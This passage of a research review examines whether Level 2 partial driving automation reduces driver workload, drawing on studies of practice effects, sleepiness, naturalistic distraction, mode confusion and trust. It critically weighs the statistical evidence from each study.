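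The ratings alone are compatible with no relief or with a drop of about 10 points, which many drivers would probably notice. An average can also hide large differences between people, such as the gap between Tesla owners and newcomers in the Netherlands. Only a few of the pooled studies compared experienced users with newcomers, so the averages cannot show how common the owners' relief is among people who use Level 2 every day.

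## Whether relief comes with practice or on longer drives

Most drivers in the experiments described so far were new to Level 2, and most drove for only 10 to 40 minutes. They may still have been learning the system, and their drives may have been too short to make them very tired. If so, relief should appear after some weeks of use, or late in a long drive.

### Before and after six weeks of commuting

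Amy McDonnell, Kaedyn Crabtree and others at the University of Utah tested the effect of practice by lending Level 2 cars to 30 people who had never used the technology. *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior Under Partial Vehicle Automation* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) gives the full results.

The volunteers were 18 to 55 years old and commuted on a highway for at least 40 minutes a day. After an hour and a half of training, they drove on two interstates, manually and with Level 2 automation, while wearing EEG electrodes and doing the detection response task (DRT). Each then took home one of five car models, drove it to work for six to eight weeks, and came back to repeat the tests.

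I-15 is busy but straight, with five lanes in each direction. I-80 winds through mountains and has two or three lanes each way. Drivers responded to the DRT slightly faster on I-15, so the researchers treat it as the easier road despite its traffic.

| Average DRT response | Before practice (ms) | After practice (ms) |
|---|---:|---:|
| I-15 (easier), manual | 431 | 419 |
| I-15 (easier), Level 2 | 476 | 439 |
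| *Extra delay with Level 2* | *45* | *20* |
| I-80 (harder), manual | 435 | 434 |
| I-80 (harder), Level 2 | 483 | 479 |
| *Extra delay with Level 2* | *48* | *45* |

Practice cut the extra delay from Level 2 by more than half on the easier road and barely changed it on the harder one. The drivers took 354 milliseconds to respond in a parked car. Manual driving added about 75 milliseconds, and Level 2 added about 40 more on average. Even after six weeks, they responded no faster with Level 2 than without it on either road.

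Neither unfamiliarity nor the effort of watching the system fully explains the results on its own, because the delay should have disappeared with practice in the first case and stayed in the second. On a straight road, a driver may soon learn that the system rarely does anything surprising. Bends give lane centring more chances to go wrong, and she has to check each bend however well she knows the car. Some drivers may also have had little practice on mountain bends, because their commutes could be on I-15, I-80 or a third interstate.

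The difference between the roads was only just statistically significant (*p* = .02), and the analysis probably overstates its strength. The researchers seem to have analysed tens of thousands of individual button presses. Their model allowed drivers to differ in overall response speed, but not in how much automation or practice affected them. More presses from the same 30 people cannot show how much other drivers would vary.

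The brain recordings showed no effect of automation or practice on theta or alpha activity. This is weak evidence that nothing changed, because alpha activity did not differ significantly even between driving and doing the DRT in a parked car. A small difference between the two driving modes could easily have failed to show up.

It is also unclear whether the faster responses on I-15 mean that supervising became easier or that drivers did less of it. Strayer and colleagues again take slow responses under Level 2 as a sign of closer attention to the road, so they interpret the improvement after practice as a sign that drivers had become less attentive. Over the weeks of commuting, the cars warned drivers more often for neglecting the wheel or the road, which fits that interpretation.

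### Less stress after a few weeks

The drivers also answered a short survey every two weeks. Among the 20 who completed all four surveys, agreement that the system reduced the stress of driving rose from 2.85 to 3.50 on a scale from 1 to 5. Most of the rise came in the first two weeks, and there was none after the fourth week. Agreement that they got "bored and sleepy" with the system on stayed low (2.25 at the start and at the end).

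In a final questionnaire, 59% of 29 drivers agreed that the system had reduced the stress of driving and 28% disagreed. Eighty-three percent said they had been able to relax with it on.

These answers are more informative than surveys of owners, who, as Strayer and colleagues point out, have paid for the technology and may want to justify the expense. The Utah drivers hadn't paid for it, but they had free use of a fairly expensive car, which might itself have made their commutes more pleasant. Stress also differs from workload, and the surveys did not include the NASA-TLX, so they can't show whether supervising came to feel less mentally demanding than driving.

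### Effort and attention during a drive

Effort, sleepiness and attention can all change over a long drive, and these changes are easy to confuse. For example, a driver who finds the third hour easy may be well rested, but she may also be sleepy or reading her messages.

The main evidence that relief takes time to appear is a 2013 simulator study by Saxby and others, which Vasta and Biondi describe. Drivers rated their workload about the same with and without automation on drives of 10 and 30 minutes. On 50-minute drives, they rated manual driving as more demanding. So experiments lasting 20 minutes could have been too short to show the benefit.

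Lower effort did not make the drivers safer, though. *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness relative to manually controlled driving* (Flynn-Evans, Wong and colleagues, 2021) reports that Saxby and others also found that people who only had to monitor the automation braked and steered later in an emergency than manual drivers, and were more likely to crash into a van. Drivers may have given low ratings at 50 minutes partly because they had stopped paying attention.

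Zhang and others found a loss of attention but no relief in a one-hour simulator experiment (*Electrophysiological frequency domain analysis of driver passive fatigue under automated driving conditions*). Twenty-four newcomers drove manually and another 24 drove with automation, and all gave NASA-TLX workload ratings every ten minutes. These ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, nor did answers to a fatigue questionnaire before and after the drive. But the automation group responded more slowly between 30 and 40 minutes (1.77 seconds, against 1.41 in manual driving) and in the last ten minutes (1.74 against 1.38).

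Zhang and others attribute this to passive fatigue. That may be right, but the difference vanished between 40 and 50 minutes, which would be odd if fatigue was building up steadily. Participants pulled over every ten minutes to fill in the ratings, so they may have recovered a little each time. Unlike in the standard DRT, drivers had to brake when a picture appeared at the side of the road, about once a minute. Those who weren't using the pedals may gradually have moved their feet away from the brake, which would slow their braking even if they noticed the picture just as quickly. The statistics also need some caution because the paper prints identical results for response time and accuracy, apparently a copying error.

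Evidence from real roads is consistent with this. In the 2023 vigilance study by Biondi and others, drivers' DRT performance declined more over eight consecutive periods with the automation on than in manual driving. These were probably the same 71 Utah drivers, whose drives lasted only about 20 minutes. If so, attention may begin to slip even on short trips.

Vasta and Biondi call the evidence on longer drives mixed, partly because they describe the Utah practice experiment as finding faster responses later in a Level 2 drive. This seems to be a misunderstanding, because the full report compares two sessions several weeks apart and gives no separate results for early and late in a drive. Without that experiment as counterevidence, the case that responses slow more quickly under Level 2 looks somewhat stronger.

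### Sleepiness

Flynn-Evans and colleagues measured sleepiness in three simulator experiments with 59 people, who slept about six hours a night on average. Each person drove manually for about 48 minutes and spent another 48 minutes monitoring a car that drove itself while keeping their hands on the wheel. The researchers counted slow rolling eye movements, which occur as people begin to fall asleep. After each drive, participants rated their sleepiness and took a five-minute reaction test, in which a response slower than half a second counted as a lapse.

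| Average, manual driving → monitoring | First experiment | Repeat | With music |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sleepiness rating (1–9) | 5.4 → 6.9 | 5.5 → 6.6 | 4.7 → 5.9 |
| Slow eye movements | 5.0 → 14.5 | 0.8 → 6.9 | 0.8 → 5.8 |
| Lapses after the drive | 1.0 → 2.3 | 0.6 → 1.7 | 0.8 → 0.5 |

Monitoring made people sleepier in all three experiments. In the third, where they listened to music of their choice, they still felt sleepier after monitoring but had no more lapses than after manual driving. An occasional non-driving task had a similar effect in Mishler and Chen's experiment.

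The simulated car never needed any help, and participants could not have taken control if it had. This is more passive than using Level 2 on a real road, so the experiments probably exaggerate the effect. In *Effects of partially automated driving on the development of driver sleepiness*, Ahlström, Zemblys and colleagues (2021) ran a more realistic test with 89 drivers on a Swedish motorway. Some drives were in the daytime after a full night's sleep, and others were at night when the drivers were short of sleep. Drivers rated themselves slightly sleepier and had longer blinks with Level 2 than in manual driving, but mainly at night. Level 2 had little or no effect on alert drivers during the day.

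Both sets of results fit Flynn-Evans and colleagues' proposal that supervising mainly reveals existing sleepiness rather than causing it. Steering keeps a tired person busy enough to stay awake, but supervising does not. Well-rested drivers have little sleepiness to reveal, which may be why workload experiments, which often test alert people, rarely detect the problem. The Utah practice experiment, for example, required participants to have slept at least six hours the night before.

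Sleepiness can also be mistaken for relief. Ahlström and colleagues recorded slower heartbeats and smaller pupils when drivers used Level 2, and researchers often interpret both as signs of lower workload. That could be correct at two in the afternoon, but at two in the morning the same readings could come from a driver who is about to fall asleep.

### What owners gain on long trips

Owners could reasonably expect the most relief on long trips, where small savings in steering and pedal work add up. Tesla owners interviewed for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* reported some relief when using Autopilot on highways. Strayer and colleagues cite surveys in which experienced users reported less stress as they became familiar with the system. These reports deserve some weight because owners are the best judges of whether a drive felt stressful.

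Owners' reports are poor evidence about sleepiness and attention, because people are bad at noticing their own lapses. An owner who arrives fresh after 400 miles also can't know how she would have felt after driving the same route manually that day, and she may feel fresh because she took more breaks or chose an easier road. None of the experiments described here compared how tired people felt after a whole day's travel with and without Level 2.

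Owners' claims do not necessarily conflict with the results of sleepiness studies. On a long daytime drive, a rested owner might do less physical work, feel less stressed and stay about as alert as she would without the system. If she keeps driving late into the evening, the system could make it harder for her to stay awake, even though the drive still feels easy.

### How much inexperience explains

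Inexperience probably explains some of the missing relief, but it affects how drivers feel more than how much attention they have to spare. After six to eight weeks, the Utah drivers found the system better at reducing stress, but their DRT responses were still slower with it on. The Tesla owners tested by Stapel and colleagues showed the same split more strongly, giving much lower workload ratings but responding more slowly overall.

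The Utah drivers may not have had enough practice to get the full benefit. A driver who commuted 40 minutes a day, went without the automation one day a week and had it on for about 70% of the remaining time would use it for only about 11 hours in six weeks. Many owners have used it for far longer. Strayer and colleagues suggest that workload might fall further with longer practice, though they expect drivers' engagement to fall too.

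Comparing owners with novices can't show how much practice helps, because people who enjoy a test drive are more likely to buy the car. People who find supervising the system tiresome are more likely to buy something else or leave the system off. Suppose that only the 59% of Utah drivers who said the system reduced their stress bought a car with it. Nearly all of those buyers would report relief in a survey, even if practice had no effect.

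## When drivers use the system in daily life, and what they do with it on

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers decided when drivers had Level 2 on. In daily life drivers decide for themselves, and they mostly use it where driving is already easy, which limits how much work it can save them. This also makes recordings of everyday driving hard to interpret, because driving conditions tend to differ between when the system is on and when it is off.

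### How much drivers use it, and where

In *Understanding the Impact of Technology*, Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich (2019) analysed two naturalistic studies from the area around Washington, D.C. The first was a 12-month study of people driving their own cars, and the analysis includes 30 of them. In the second, 120 people each borrowed a car for four weeks. The owners had automatic steering and speed control on at the same time for 12% of their driving time, and the borrowers for 17%.

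At that rate of use, the system can't reduce an owner's total driving workload much. If it removed a quarter of her workload whenever it was on, and all her driving was equally demanding, the total would fall by 3%.

Those shares include driving on city streets, whereas *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* covers only interstates. Its 30 drivers are the Utah commuters from the practice experiment. On days when they could choose whether to use Level 2, they had it on 77% of the time (124 of 161 hours), though individuals ranged from 25% to 99%. The researchers had encouraged them to use it as often as they felt comfortable, which probably raised the figure. For *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) told 29 people in the Boston area to drive a borrowed Volvo as they would their own car. These drivers had Level 2 on for only about 23% of their time on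 highways.

Drivers did not use the system more with practice. The Utah commuters' use stayed about the same over six to eight weeks, and they took just as long to switch the system back on after it went off. The Boston drivers used automation slightly less in the second half of their four weeks.

In both Virginia Tech samples, drivers used Level 2 mostly on interstates and in steadily flowing traffic. The Utah researchers counted the poor conditions present at each moment, such as slow traffic, bad weather or roadworks. Drivers used the system less when one such condition was present, and less still when there were two or more.

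Traffic complexity may affect whether drivers use the system more than how mentally busy they are. In *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control*, Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue (2025) let 29 people switch adaptive cruise control on and off as they liked in a simulator. They used it less in complex traffic, but doing mental arithmetic made no significant difference. The study tested only Level 1 automation, and, unusually, the simulated car's brake pedal had no effect while the cruise control was on. That alone could have discouraged people from using it in dense traffic.

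### One day a week without automation

To separate the effect of automation from the effect of the road, the Utah researchers chose one day a week at random and told each commuter not to use the system that day. They compared that day with another from the same week, with similar weather, when the commuter was free to use the system. They coded 297 hours of video. Coders first recorded what the driver was doing, with tape over the part of their screen that showed whether the automation was on. They then removed the tape and recorded whether it was on.

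A hypothetical commute shows why the day when drivers may not use the system matters. Suppose a 40-minute trip has 30 easy minutes and 10 hard ones, and the driver uses Level 2 only on the easy part, where it lowers her workload by a quarter but doesn't change how often she yawns.

| Invented figures | Easy 30 minutes | Hard 10 minutes | Whole trip |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Workload, forbidden day (all manual) | 20 | 60 | 30 |
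| Workload, ordinary day (Level 2 on the easy part) | 15 | 60 | 26.25 |
| Yawns per hour, either day | 4 | 1 | 3.25 |

The system saves 5 points of workload on the easy part of the trip and 3.75 over the whole trip. A researcher who saw only the ordinary day might conclude that it saves 45, because workload is 15 with the system on and 60 with it off. The same researcher would find four times as much yawning with the system on and might wrongly blame the automation, because drivers yawn more on easy roads. Comparing driving with the system on to the day when it is forbidden removes most of this bias, because the driver then covers the easy part manually too. Some bias remains because that day also includes the hard part.

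The example also shows that Level 2 gives less relief when drivers switch it off for the hardest parts of a trip. The hard 10 minutes account for half of the driver's total work, and the system is off during them. If it saved a quarter of the work there as well, the average for the trip would fall by 7.5 points, twice as much as it does now. But supervising the system through roadworks may be harder than steering through them, and if so, she is right to switch it off.

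The fatigue results in Utah resemble the yawns in the example. Drivers yawned, nodded or had heavy eyelids more often with Level 2 on than when they had chosen to drive manually (*p* = .016), but not significantly more often than on days when they were forbidden to use it (*p* = .35). Judging by the test statistics, fatigue on forbidden days was roughly halfway between the other two. If automation had no effect, it should have been closer to fatigue with Level 2 on, because drivers normally used Level 2 for most of the trip. Automation may therefore still increase fatigue slightly, but most of the apparent effect could come from when people choose to use it.

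Texting was likewise more common with Level 2 on than when drivers chose to drive manually, but not significantly more common than on days when Level 2 was forbidden. Drivers used their phones more as the weeks went by, with or without automation, apparently because they were getting used to the car or the cameras. Listening to the radio was the only activity significantly more common with Level 2 than in both kinds of manual driving.

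System warnings became more frequent over the weeks, reaching nearly two a minute for some drivers, who treated them as a nuisance to silence with a light push on the wheel. The researchers took the increase as a sign that drivers had become more relaxed about monitoring. However, 29 of the 30 commuters had cars that checked only for force on the steering wheel, while the other had a car that tracked the driver's eyes. The warnings therefore mostly show that drivers were resting their hands more lightly or taking them off, which could reflect inattention or some of the physical relief that people buy these systems for.

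### Owners and borrowers behaved differently

Dunn and colleagues had no day when drivers were forbidden to use Level 2, but they tried to make the comparison fair for the owners by matching 200 ten-second clips with the system on to clips with it off. Each matched clip showed the same driver on the same day of the week, at a similar time and speed, when the system was available. They did not match the borrowers' clips, which were 15 seconds long and came from several thousand stretches of driving above 40 mph.

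| Share of clips, time or glances | Owners, Level 2 on | Owners, off | Borrowers, Level 2 on | Borrowers, off |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clips with a non-driving task | 58% | 47% | 60% | 69% |
| Time with eyes off the road ahead | 20.3% | 13.0% | 16.8% | 18.1% |
| Glances away that lasted over 2 seconds | 4.4% | 0.2% | 3.4% | 3.3% |
| Clips at least 10 mph over the limit | 11% | 17.5% | 19% | 16% |

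With Level 2 on, owners did more non-driving tasks and looked away for longer, but they sped less often. Borrowers did fewer non-driving tasks with the system on and sped more often, and their glances changed little. The drop in speeding among owners is evidence against the idea, suggested by self-regulation theories, that drivers might use their spare attention to go faster, because experienced owners would be the most likely to do so.

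Dunn and colleagues proposed that drivers go through three phases. In the novelty phase, they test the system and don't fully trust it. In the second, they know how it works and may start relying on it too much. In the third, they are experienced users who may have too little to do and become drowsy or inattentive. On this account, the drivers who borrowed their cars were in the novelty phase throughout.

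This is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from comparing two different groups of people. The borrowers had received detailed training that owners rarely get when they buy a car. Some of the owners' cars also had lane keeping assistance instead of lane centring, so they were not really Level 2. The Teslas in the sample did have lane centring, and their owners did about as many non-driving tasks with the system on as with it off. However, a larger share of their glances at things unrelated to driving were long than in the sample as a whole.

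Borrowers also showed more drowsiness than experienced owners, the opposite of what the theory predicts, since borrowers should have been too busy learning to get drowsy. They showed signs of drowsiness in 5.4% of the analysable clips with Level 2 on, compared with 0.6% for the owners across all modes. Dunn and colleagues suggest that the owners may have taken shorter trips or driven more in the daytime.

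The borrowers chose Level 2 for easy roads, where drivers have more opportunity to do other things. That should have made the system look more distracting than it was, but it looked less distracting, which makes the borrowers' caution harder to dismiss. New users probably watch the road a little more conscientiously with the system on, at least for the first few weeks.

Other recordings show a similar pattern to the owners'. In *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?*, Klauer, Dunn and colleagues found that drivers did non-driving tasks more often, and spent a larger share of their time on them, when Level 2 was on than when it was available but off.

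### Does distraction grow within a month?

Following the same people over time is a better test of whether experience changes behaviour. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) lent ten people a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system. The longer they used it, the more likely they were to handle a phone or take both hands off the wheel. According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, the chance that a driver would seem disengaged had more than doubled by the end of the month.

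*Rinse and repeat* reanalyses these ten drivers as group A and adds two more groups. It counts a wider range of activities that occupy the eyes and hands, including eating and grooming as well as using phones and the car's controls.

| Share of highway time spent on such activities | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Manual, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 12.8% | 15.2% |
| Level 2, weeks 1–2 | 5.7% | 7.4% | 31.8% |
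| Manual, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| Level 2, weeks 3–4 | 18.8% | 24.7% | 33.7% |
| *Hours with Level 2 on, weeks 3–4* | *1.0* | *0.6* | *7.9* |

In groups A and B, drivers were at first less occupied with other activities under Level 2 than in manual driving, and later more occupied, as Dunn and colleagues' phases would predict. But the later figures come from very little driving. In the last two weeks, group B's ten drivers had Level 2 on for a total of about 36 minutes and spent about nine of those minutes on other activities. Almost all of that was eating, drinking, grooming and the like, and hardly any involved a phone or screen. One or two drivers eating on the way to work could account for those nine minutes.

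Group C supplied most of the data and did not show the change. From the start, its nine drivers were busy with other things for about a third of the time they had Level 2 on. They drove more than twice as much as either other group, their cars had newer software, and their training had focused on the system's benefits rather than its limits. In the published version of the study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) suggest that driving a lot on roads where the system works well may lead drivers to take up other activities sooner.

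That may be right, but these drivers could also choose when to use the system, and there was no day when they were forbidden to use it. If they drove manually mostly in heavy traffic, the traffic would account for some of the difference between the modes. By weeks 3 and 4, the difference in group C was no longer statistically significant.

### Rest, distraction or neither

If Level 2 frees some of a driver's attention, she could rest, do something else, or watch the car. Newcomers seem mostly to watch the car. The Virginia Tech borrowers and Reagan and colleagues' groups A and B all did fewer other things under Level 2 at first, which fits the high workload newcomers report in experiments. Owners and the heavier users in group C did more. This agrees with the pooled finding that drivers look away from the road more with Level 2 on, but results from the days when the Utah drivers were forbidden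 to use it suggest that part of the difference may come from the roads.

Even where drivers do more non-driving tasks with the system on, the automation may not be the reason. Dunn and colleagues point out that a driver may switch the system on because she already wants to answer a message. In that case Level 2 makes the message easier to deal with, as it did in the experiments with an assigned non-driving task. She may also be safer than if she had answered while steering, but she is no more rested. Horrey's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* describes a study that should help settle whether the automation prompts these tasks. It will use data from a recent naturalistic study of more than 230 drivers, each observed for up to 18 months, to examine whether drivers switch Level 2 on when they plan to do something else or are getting drowsy.

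Rest is the hardest of the three to detect because a driver who is relaxing and one who is concentrating hard can look the same on video. The best evidence for it comes from the Utah commuters, who reported less stress after a few weeks. Over the same weeks, they listened to the radio more with the system on than on days when they were forbidden to use it, but did little else differently. These commuters, at least, seem to have used a modest amount of relief to make the drive more pleasant. They also knew that a camera was filming them and had agreed not to carry passengers, so they had fewer temptations than most drivers.

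IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes another study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which many people using Tesla's Autopilot learned the timing of its attention reminders well enough to stop them from escalating. Some then carried on with what they were doing, pausing briefly whenever a reminder was due. This adds a small task to the drive, since a driver who is sending messages, for example, also has to keep the reminders from escalating.

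### Losing track of what the car is doing

A driver can only supervise properly if she knows which parts of the driving the car is handling. When she gets this wrong (mode confusion), she may feel relieved of a task that neither she nor the car is doing.

*Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?* (Banks, Eriksson and colleagues) studied video of 12 people driving a Tesla Model S for about 40 minutes on roads in Warwickshire, England. All had used driver assistance before. Four of them, on five occasions in total, believed that Autopilot was on when it was off. Some had not switched it on properly. Others had switched it off by nudging the wheel without noticing, or had misread the display.

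One of these drivers wanted to see whether the car would take an exit by itself. The driver signalled, asked "will it do it?" and held both hands just off the wheel, ready to step in. A small touch on the wheel had already switched Autopilot off, so for a moment nobody was steering. When the car failed to take the exit, the driver took the wheel and told the safety driver, "Don't worry, I had a handle on it."

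Another driver let go of the wheel as soon as Autopilot was on and watched the surroundings. The driver missed a visual warning to hold the wheel that appeared after 60 seconds. When a tone sounded 15 seconds later, the driver seemed not to know what it meant, and took the wheel only after the safety driver explained. Banks and colleagues note that supervising the system involves watching both the road and the display, so looking at the road more leaves less time for the display.

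Five confusions in about eight hours of driving is probably more than usual. The video came from an experiment on switching between manual and automated driving, so the researchers repeatedly prompted participants to switch, and each switch could cause confusion. The drivers were also new to the car, which ran an early version of its software. However, a third of them became confused even though they were alert, knew they were responsible for the car and had a safety driver beside them.

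Drivers of newer cars still have trouble telling automation modes apart, as Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson found when they studied people using a vehicle with several levels of automation. *Mind Over Matter*, a field study by Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson, reports that drivers confused the modes whatever the interface looked like, and traces much of the trouble to drivers' preconceptions about the system.

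Some owners are wrong about whether their car has these systems at all. Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do I have it?*, surveyed 1,487 people in the United States whose cars, according to a catalogue, came with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping assistance as standard. Seventeen percent said their car had no adaptive cruise control, and 29% said it had no lane keeping assistance. People who were wrong or unsure often said they had never tried the system or had too little information about it. Those who were right and sure tended to mention having used the system, clear signals in the car or an explanation from the dealer.

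The survey did not ask about lane centring, so it can't show how many people own a Level 2 car without knowing it. Some probably do, and they get no relief from the system. They may also be startled if they switch part of it on by accident.

### What crash rates can and can't show

Lennox, Scully and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Driver Assistance Technology*, reviewed the crash studies and found that every statistically significant result pointed to lower risk with Level 2. All four worked at Exponent, Inc., a consulting firm. The results are mostly from figures published by Tesla and insurance comparisons between cars with and without the system, which can't show whether it was on. The reviewers adjusted Tesla's figures to account for drivers using Autopilot mainly on highways, but not for drivers choosing it in better weather or lighter traffic. The Insurance Institute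 for Highway Safety doubts that Level 2 itself prevents crashes. Crash rates also don't measure how demanding driving is. A driver may avoid a crash because the car brakes while she daydreams, or because she has worked hard watching for its mistakes.

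## What owners and new users expect, and how far they trust the system

How much relief a driver gets from Level 2 depends partly on how far she trusts it. Her trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. On the commute with the long bend and the roadworks, a driver with well-calibrated trust lets the car steer round the bend while she watches the road, then takes over before the cones.

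A driver who trusts the system too little either checks every correction it makes, which adds work, or switches it off and gets no help. If she trusts it too much, she might read a message while the car follows a lorry. The drive then feels easier only because she has stopped watching the road, which is still part of her job.

Even drivers whose trust exactly matched what a Level 2 system can do would not find it as restful as Level 3, because they would know they had to keep watching. Better-calibrated trust can only spare them unnecessary checking.

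### Trust can grow without knowledge

The Department for Transport's review found that drivers generally trust Level 2 systems and that their trust tends to grow with use. This growth in trust is an improvement only if they trusted the system too little to begin with. The review also describes a 2018 study by Walker and others, in which a real drive lowered people's trust in the system's ability to cope with situations such as rain, darkness or a deer on the road. They hadn't met all of these situations on the drive, but they seem to have learned enough about the system to recognise what it might not handle.

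Other evidence in the review is less encouraging. DeGuzman and Donmez surveyed 369 Canadian drivers who had used these systems. Those who believed they understood the technology trusted it more, but those who scored higher on a knowledge test did not. In a 2024 survey in China by Zhang and others, people who had used Tesla's Autopilot for longer trusted it more, yet Tesla owners knew no more about it than people who had never owned a Tesla. Only 9% of the more than 700 respondents knew that Autopilot could not accurately detect pedestrians at night. Drivers can become more relaxed over months of uneventful driving without learning when the system will fail.

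Wrong expectations can also make a system seem worse than it is. In a naturalistic study of 50 drivers by Kim and others (2022), some complained about how their cars handled sharp curves, faded lane markings or vehicles cutting in. The systems were working within their design limits, but the drivers had expected more. Such disappointment could contribute to the frustration some drivers report with Level 2.

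### When drivers trust the system too little

The effect of low trust is easiest to see at Level 3, where drivers don't have to supervise. Schwindt-Drews, Storms and colleagues (2023), in *Acceptance and Trust*, had 30 people try Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot for the first time on a German motorway. The system drove in traffic at up to 60 km/h, in stretches averaging about three minutes. Everyone felt safe, and average trust on a seven-point scale rose from 4.8 before the drive to 6.1 after it. But nine felt unable to turn away from the road because they believed they had to monitor the car, and four said using the system was as strenuous as driving.

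Four of the 30 participants found the system as demanding as manual driving, so the paper's summary overstates the result when it says that drivers found this. But those four show that some new users keep supervising when they don't need to, and so get no relief. The participants on the Stuttgart test track, who found Level 3 much easier than manual driving, had no traffic to worry about.

Drivers who don't trust a Level 2 system can switch it off. Delft University of Technology asked drivers about this in an online questionnaire between November 2020 and January 2021. In *Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers...*, Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2023) analysed 628 of the responses. Seventy-six percent of drivers said they switched the system off when they did not trust it, and 68% when driving was fun. Far fewer said they did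 so when they noticed they were getting bored (26%) or sleepy (22%).

Switching the system off out of distrust is often sensible, for example at roadworks. It becomes a problem when the system would have helped, which researchers call disuse. The questionnaire didn't cover where drivers switched the system off, so its results can't distinguish good judgment from disuse. Drivers who switch it off because they enjoy driving aren't making a mistake either. The low figure for switching it off when sleepy is more worrying, because tired people tend to get sleepier monitoring a car than steering it.

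The Department for Transport describes an on-road study by Ebinger and others (2023) in which drivers who trusted the system less also used it less. The researchers suggested that such drivers never get the good experiences that might change their minds. Surveys of regular users mostly miss these people. Nordhoff and colleagues, for instance, excluded anyone who used the system less than once a month, so their results probably understate how often low trust keeps drivers from getting relief.

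### Owners who would treat the car as self-driving

Many regular users have the opposite problem. For *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) surveyed 604 people by phone and online, and asked whether they were comfortable treating their systems as self-driving, which no Level 2 system is. Owners of the three systems in the survey also differed, according to Torque News.

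| | Super Cruise | Autopilot | ProPILOT Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users surveyed | 200 | 202 | 202 |
| Comfortable treating it as self-driving | 53% | 42% | 12% |
| Hands on the wheel | Not required under certain conditions | Required | Required |
| Owners | Mostly men, most over 50 | Mostly men, a quarter under 35 | Men and women about equally, all ages |

With about 200 people in each group, chance could easily shift each percentage by several points. Shifts of that size are far too small to explain the gap between ProPILOT Assist and the other two systems, but the 11-point gap between Super Cruise and Autopilot is less certain.

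Hands-free driving may encourage people to think of a car as self-driving, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Autopilot users had to hold the wheel too. Torque News suggests that the names matter, since "Autopilot" brings airliners to mind while "ProPILOT Assist" sounds like help for a driver. The buyers may also have differed from the start. Mueller and colleagues concluded that system design seems to contribute, but warned that one group's attitudes may not generalise to other owners. Researchers would have to assign similar drivers to different systems to separate the system's effect from the owner's.

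The title of IIHS's 2022 announcement of the results, *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, blurs the difference between being comfortable treating a car as self-driving and actually doing so. Still, users of all three systems said they were more likely to do other things while driving with the system on than when driving unassisted. Super Cruise and Autopilot users were especially likely to report activities that took their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road. Many of them also said they could do such things better and more often with the system on. According to Fierce Sensors' *Many US drivers treat their partially automated cars as fully self-driving*, 40% of Super Cruise and Autopilot users said the system had at some point switched off during a drive and would not come back on. Both systems can lock out drivers who ignore their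 warnings, so some of these users had probably stopped supervising for a while.

Most users said that attention reminders and lockouts were helpful and made them feel safer, although some found them annoying and tried to get round them.

The survey did not measure workload. But if an owner values the system because it lets her do other things, much of the relief she feels may come from neglecting the road. The answers also date from 2022 or earlier, and the systems and their safeguards have changed since.

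### Do drivers who trust the system watch the road less?

The results of the Delft questionnaire are more reassuring. *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars* (Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues, 2021) reported on 1,137 respondents, although only about 600 to 650 answered most of the attitude questions. This was an earlier analysis of the same questionnaire, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

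Eighty-nine percent of respondents trusted the car to keep its speed and distance, and 72% trusted it to stay in the centre of the lane, but 41% were sometimes unwilling to hand over control. Eighty-two percent felt relaxed most of the time, and only 11% felt bored. Eighty-eight percent said they monitored the car's performance most of the time, and 22% agreed that they did other things while using the system.

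These were not typical drivers. The researchers recruited them at Tesla charging stations, through owners' clubs and social media, and among employees of Toyota Motor Europe, where one of the researchers worked. People who join an owners' club probably like their cars more than most owners do. Eighty percent of the drivers were men, 35% drove a Tesla and 25% a Toyota. Some may not have had Level 2, because drivers could take part if their car had adaptive cruise control and a lane departure warning.

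These drivers may also have overstated how carefully they monitored, because they knew they were supposed to watch the road. Even so, only 62% said they always watched the road with Level 2, compared with 79% in manual driving. They also reported more texting and looking at the landscape. In camera recordings, the owners studied by Dunn and colleagues likewise looked away from the road more with Level 2 on.

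In their later analysis, Nordhoff and colleagues used a structural equation model to test whether drivers who trusted the system more also did more non-driving tasks. This kind of model estimates several relationships at once between attitudes that researchers infer from groups of questions. With perceived safety held constant, drivers whose trust was one standard deviation higher reported doing about 0.3 standard deviations more of these tasks (standardised coefficient 0.309). The model explained only 9% of the differences between drivers in these tasks, so trust is at most a small part of why some drivers do more of them.

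The link is also fragile. When the researchers added age, personality and the car's performance to the model, they reported two different values for the link, 0.309 and −0.044. The larger value is hard to reconcile with the expanded model, which explained only 1.3% of the differences in non-driving tasks, so the link may have disappeared. However, the expanded model also fitted the data worse than the original, so it is not a strong reason to dismiss the link altogether.

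The model also can't show whether trust or the behavior came first. A driver might answer messages because she trusts the car, or she might trust it more after answering a few messages without coming to harm. Researchers choose the direction of each effect before they fit the model. The model in the 2021 paper, for example, has perceived safety leading to trust, but the paper cites other studies whose models have the effect running the other way.

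### How new users' attitudes changed

Following the same people over time avoids some of these problems. In the study by Strayer and colleagues, the 20 Utah commuters who completed every survey grew more trusting and less stressed over their six to eight weeks with the cars.

| Average answer, 1 to 5 | Start | End |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trust in the systems | 3.25 | 3.75 |
| Usefulness of the systems | 3.55 | 4.10 |
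| "I am anxious and nervous" with them on | 3.15 | 2.70 |
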